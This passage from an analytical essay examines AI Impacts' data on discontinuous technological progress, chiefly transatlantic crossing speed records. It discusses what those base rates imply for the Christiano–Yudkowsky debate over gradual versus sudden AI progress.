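With this correction, the Concorde was only 88 knots faster than the B-58. The record had risen by 33.8 knots a year from 1937 to the B-58's flight, so this gain equals less than three years of progress, but it took twelve. The Concorde therefore arrived nearly ten years behind the trend instead of making a 19-year jump. If the trend is treated as exponential, the Concorde was already 2 years behind before the correction, and the B-58 was about 9 years ahead, just short of a discontinuity.

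The data also lack earlier jet records. FAI's *Burl B. Davenport (USA)* lists a KC-135, an American military tanker, flying from New York to London at 1,014 km/h, about 548 knots, in June 1958. This was faster than the flight just over three months later that AI Impacts counted as the record. Using the KC-135 as the previous record-holder reduces the B-58's jump to 17.5 years on the linear reading and about 5 on the exponential one.

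The Canberra, a British jet bomber, had raised the record before that. RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1951* reports a flight of 2,072 miles from Northern Ireland to Newfoundland in 4 hours 18 minutes, or about 419 knots. In August 1952 a Canberra crossed in both directions in one day. Learning on Screen's *Canberra*, a newsreel commentary, gives about 600 mph (521 knots) for the return leg. FAI's *Roland Prosper Beamont (GBR)* lists the round trip at 663 km/h (358 knots), an average that evidently includes the time on the ground.

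Neither Canberra flight was as much as five years ahead of the linear trend from 1937, so they fill in part of the long gap between the Constellation and the jets of 1958 without creating new jumps. They also reduce the R-7 missile's linear jump. The payload series still had the Constellation's 288 knots as the record in 1957, and replacing it with the faster Canberra flight lowers the jump from about 520 years to about 370.

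Adding the B-58 doesn't change the SR-71's 21-year jump, since the first and last records in its trend stay the same. The jump's date is more doubtful. *This week in Beale History* (Trujillo 2014) describes the crossing of 1 September 1974 as a trip to put the plane on display at the Farnborough Air Show in England, but SR-71s had been based in California since January 1966. AI Impacts counts what a craft could have done, whether or not it did. If the SR-71 could already have crossed at that speed in 1966, it was about 14 years ahead of the trend then, and the Concorde never held the record.

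Limiting the series to airliners would probably restore the Concorde's jump, but it would also remove Alcock and Brown's bomber, which accounts for the only robust jump in the series.

### Do neglected records jump more?

Liner speeds rose in small steps while companies were competing for the Blue Riband, whereas aircraft made larger jumps at a time when, in AI Impacts' view, fewer people were trying to break the Atlantic record. AI Impacts took this as weak evidence that jumps are more likely in measures that receive less attention. Its example was the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, made in 1979 by a plane built in 1965. Judging by the captain's account, he had decided to try it not long before, without a major effort.

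The liners fit this idea well. Governments subsidised many of the fastest ships. The builder of the *Oregon* sacrificed comfort and economy for speed, yet his ship gained only a ten-year lead. Sempere found no discontinuities in liner crossing times between 1833 and 1952. The SR-71 fits too, because its owners had it for eight years before they used it to set an Atlantic record.

The 1919 flight does not fit, because a large prize had drawn several teams into the contest. Interest in crossing speed also continued afterwards. Learning on Screen's *NoS 106623 commentary* describes another Canberra flight, from London to New York and back, that set three Atlantic records in one day, with official observers timing each stage to a tenth of a second. According to Press, the B-58 flew to mark the anniversary of Charles Lindbergh's solo crossing, as had the jet fighter that set the previous New York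 to Paris record in 1957. This Day in Aviation's *26 May 1961* adds that the bomber's crew won two aviation trophies. RAF's *trans atlantic air race* describes another contest, which the *Daily Mail* later sponsored, between the tops of the Post Office Tower in London and the Empire State Building in New York.

Attention also affects how complete the historical record is. Historians have compiled and argued over lists of Blue Riband winners for more than a century, while the researchers had to gather aircraft records from scattered sources and missed at least four. A missing record can make two modest steps look like one large jump, so some of the contrast between the periods may come from gaps in the data. The change from propellers to jets and then to supersonic flight could also have produced larger steps, however many people were competing. Grace still listed the effect of effort on jumps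 as an open question in 2020. The limit on range better explains the 1919 jump, because it accounts for the bomber's large lead even though many people were attempting the flight.

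## How the cases were used to argue about sudden AI progress

AI Impacts meant its count of past jumps as a starting estimate for AI. If only one technology in a hundred had ever made a large jump, a forecaster would need strong evidence about AI to think one likely there, but much weaker evidence would be enough if half had. The researchers also wanted to know whether past jumps happened under the conditions people cite when they predict one in AI. For example, some expect AI to jump suddenly because its progress depends on new ideas, so it would help to know whether other such fields have jumped more than the rest.

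### How often large jumps happened

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, ten of which produced large robust jumps. The studies of airspeed, altitude, passenger crossings and military deliveries contain 20 of the discontinuities, including four made by ships. They also contain three of the ten events: the Paris Gun, Alcock and Brown's crossing, and the first intercontinental missile.

These counts give very different probabilities depending on the question.

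| Measure of frequency | Large robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average rate per trend per year | 0.1% |
| Share of new records that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Average share of a trend's total progress that came in such jumps | 14% |

Someone estimating the chance that AI will ever make such a jump would start from 32%. For a jump in the next twenty years, they would start from about 2%, at 0.1% a year. The last row fits the AI debate best, because people mostly ask whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, gradually or in a leap. If about a seventh of all progress came in large jumps, a level picked at random had roughly a one in seven chance of falling inside one, which is how Grace reads the figure in her summary.

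The yearly rate is the least reliable of the four. It averages the rates of the individual trends, so long and short trends count equally. When the researchers pooled the years from all the trends, they got about 0.02%, but that result depends heavily on a few trends with thousands of years of poor data.

All these figures are at best a loose upper bound, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Even that bound is approximate, because they examined only part of some trends' histories and may have missed jumps in the rest.

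Sempere tried to get around the problem with a more neutral sample. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies, from aviation to condoms, and gives Sempere's judgment of whether the history of each plausibly contains a jump. Between 8% and 24% had a big jump, depending on how strictly one counts. Sempere made these judgments by reading histories, without calculating years of progress, and included first appearances. Aviation is on the list because of the Wright brothers' first flight, which AI Impacts would have excluded.

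A member of the AI Impacts team replied by comparing the two lists. The team had also investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, and Sempere had marked all but one of them as plausibly big jumps. The team had found large robust jumps in three, or about 42% without the doubtful case. The team member argues that the true rate is substantially lower, although the comparison alone would suggest that 32% is too low. The reasons given are that the team had looked at the most promising cases, and that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, most of which may never have jumped.

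### Counting the same jump more than once

Four of the ten events come from three series of Atlantic speeds, for passengers, military payloads and short messages. Grace lists this among the patterns in the data. The three series largely describe the same history, since messages and weapons crossed no faster than passengers until the telegraph and the missile. The pattern therefore may not mean that ocean crossings are especially prone to jumps. Because of this overlap, Columbus's second voyage appears three times among the 39 large discontinuities, and Alcock and Brown's flight appears twice among the 14 that are also robust. Ten separate events produced the 16 discontinuities in the three series.

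Elsewhere in the collection, the Pyramid of Djoser likewise accounts for three of the 14 large robust jumps and the *Great Eastern* for two, because the researchers measured the height of structures and the size of ships in several ways.

One way to avoid double counting is to count subjects instead of trends. Merging the Atlantic studies reduces the 21 areas to 19, of which seven (37%) have a large robust jump: structures, ships, Atlantic crossings, altitude, bridges, explosives and superconductors. If the sounding balloons disqualify the Paris Gun, altitude drops out and the share falls to 32%, the same as the published figure. Double counting therefore doesn't inflate the percentage much, but it makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is, since with 19 areas a single subject moves the result by five percentage points.

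### What tended to come with a jump

Grace noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. By her quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. The Fairey Delta 2's jump in airspeed also coincided with a change in rate. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would suggest that more fast progress will follow, though she cautions that somebody should check the pattern before relying on it.

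The 14 out of 15 figure is also less useful to a forecaster than it looks, because it covers only trends that had a change in rate. Someone who has just seen a jump wants to know how often a change in rate comes with it. Of the 20 trends with a jump, 14 also had a change in rate. The chance is probably lower for any single jump, because those 20 trends averaged more than four jumps each.

Part of the link may also come from the method. Because the researchers started a new trend only after two discontinuities in a row, the first records after progress sped up could count as discontinuities even if there had been no sudden jump. The only reason this didn't happen with land speed records is that they came so close together. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the growth in the record rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, but no record was ten years ahead of a straight line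 through the earlier ones.

The researchers also sorted their measures by how closely they matched the activity's purpose. A *feature* is a good quality that is not the main point, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* measure roughly captures what the activity is for, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. Features of products jumped far more often than anything else.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
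|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The Paris Gun set a height record but was a poor weapon, which shows how one feature can jump without much progress in the activity as a whole. A measure that included accuracy and cost would have improved much less.

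Grace gives two other reasons why features might appear to jump more often. People may be better at spotting jumps in features, so more of the features that jumped reached the researchers. Features are also easier to measure. Only three trends were meant to measure overall value after costs. None of them jumped, but the data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed a jump. The duplicate series for ships also inflate the count in the top row.

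Technical features, such as light intensity and the energy of particle accelerators, jumped less than product features did. The technical features are the collection's closest test of whether fields that depend on new ideas jump more, so this result is weak evidence against a common reason for expecting a leap in AI.

### Which kind of measure AI resembles

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a discontinuity. The rating of the best chess program, taken from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list for 1984 to 2018, rose so smoothly that a point about four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. In image recognition, AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend, even when the researchers checked the logarithm and the inverse of its error rate for a hidden jump.

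Grace thinks two trends are too few to show whether AI behaves like other technologies. Both also look like measures of performance, and the researchers found no large jumps in that kind of measure for any product. The trends' smoothness may therefore reflect the choice of measure more than anything about AI. And the data end in 2012 and 2018, before most of the abilities of large language models had become apparent.

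Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports a later exchange about whether language models had followed an earlier trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the trend on one standard test. The writer Gwern replied that people could not tell from the score what the models would be able to do. Gwern argued that a small improvement in prediction could turn a toy into a useful tool, and that nobody had known in advance at what score that would happen.

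Both could be right, because they were talking about different measures. Prediction improved smoothly while particular abilities appeared abruptly. This is roughly what one would expect from the table if an ability such as arithmetic is a feature of a model and not its overall performance. But the people most worried about AI are often worried about particular abilities, such as inventing weapons, so smooth improvement on average does little to reassure them.

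### The debate over gradual and sudden AI

Alexander's essay describes a dispute between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects it to happen suddenly. Christiano still expects change that is fast by ordinary standards, predicting that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He argues that inventors can usually build a slightly worse version of something first, and that this version is usually useful too. Alexander notes that Christiano names no specific technologies to support this, and points readers to Grace for plenty of examples.

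This use of her work is fair but incomplete. Only 1.4% of new records were large robust jumps, and the researchers found no discontinuity in nearly half the trends. But Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though "still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. Then the team received better suggestions and also found jumps where it had not been looking for them.

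As the work circulated, people seem to have forgotten the more surprising half of that conclusion. One reader who went back to her post after two years was startled by how many jumps it contained. The reader had remembered it as showing that jumps barely happen, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception.

AI Impacts' own writing supports both readings. In an article last updated in May 2020, AI Impacts still described the base rate of large jumps as "extremely low". It knew of no compelling argument for expecting a higher chance in AI, though it called the question open. Six weeks earlier, Grace had reported that 32% of the trends contained at least one large jump. The two statements are compatible if the article refers to the chance in a given year and Grace's figure refers to the chance over a trend's whole recorded history.

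In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky says the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, and did not do it by giving an earlier failed plane four times the wingspan. He expects the first transformative AI to arrive the same way, once somebody discovers how to make a machine truly intelligent. Christiano answers that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered to anyone, and that this is also why so few people had been working on flight.

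AI Impacts' data cannot settle whether the Wrights' first flight was a leap, because the method leaves out first appearances. Planes then took another sixteen years to break the Atlantic crossing speed record, which favors Christiano because anyone watching had plenty of warning. But when they did, the record jumped all at once, even though planes had been improving steadily. This resembles another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that progress can look smooth on the right graph and still be sudden in the ways people care about.

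One contributor to the debate used the investigation to argue that progress is gradual by default, with jumps only where there is a specific reason. The reason may be physical, as with a nuclear bomb, which needs a chain reaction to work at all. Or it may be that hardly anyone is trying, which the contributor thought mainly explained the first aeroplane. On this view, only a physical reason could apply to AI, since valuable AI attracts heavy investment. Christiano makes a similar point about AlphaGo, a Go program that was much better than its predecessors. He thinks too few people had been interested to make the smaller improvements that would have come before it.

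The 1919 crossing is a problem for this argument, because the record jumped despite a large prize and several rival teams. The comparison with AI depends on whether AI has a threshold like the range planes needed to cross the Atlantic. Christiano thinks AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that the mediocre version will already speed up research. AI would then resemble the liners, for which every extra knot of speed improved the record. Yudkowsky thinks further progress brings little until AI reaches a certain point and a great deal after that, so AI would resemble the planes.

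*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a set of responses from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares to Grace's earlier work, frames the disagreement in a way that fits ships and planes even better. The question is whether the main gains will come from existing systems improving along their curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. Grace answered that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the one before it. A sudden gain during a single system's training matters to her only if it makes the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor. The plane that crossed in 1919 fits both descriptions, since it was a new system on a steeper curve and was far ahead of its predecessor.

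Alexander doubts that such comparisons can decide the matter, because there are so many to choose from. Christiano prefers chess programs and ships, while Yudkowsky prefers the Wright brothers and nuclear weapons. AI Impacts studied three of these four, and its results do not fully support either man. Progress in chess was smooth and nuclear weapons were a huge jump, but ships, one of Christiano's examples, also jumped in size with the *Great Eastern*.

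Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technologies themselves. The argument over the Wright brothers fits that description well. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that the Flyer flew and that it had little practical use, but they disagree about which of those facts is the better guide to AI.
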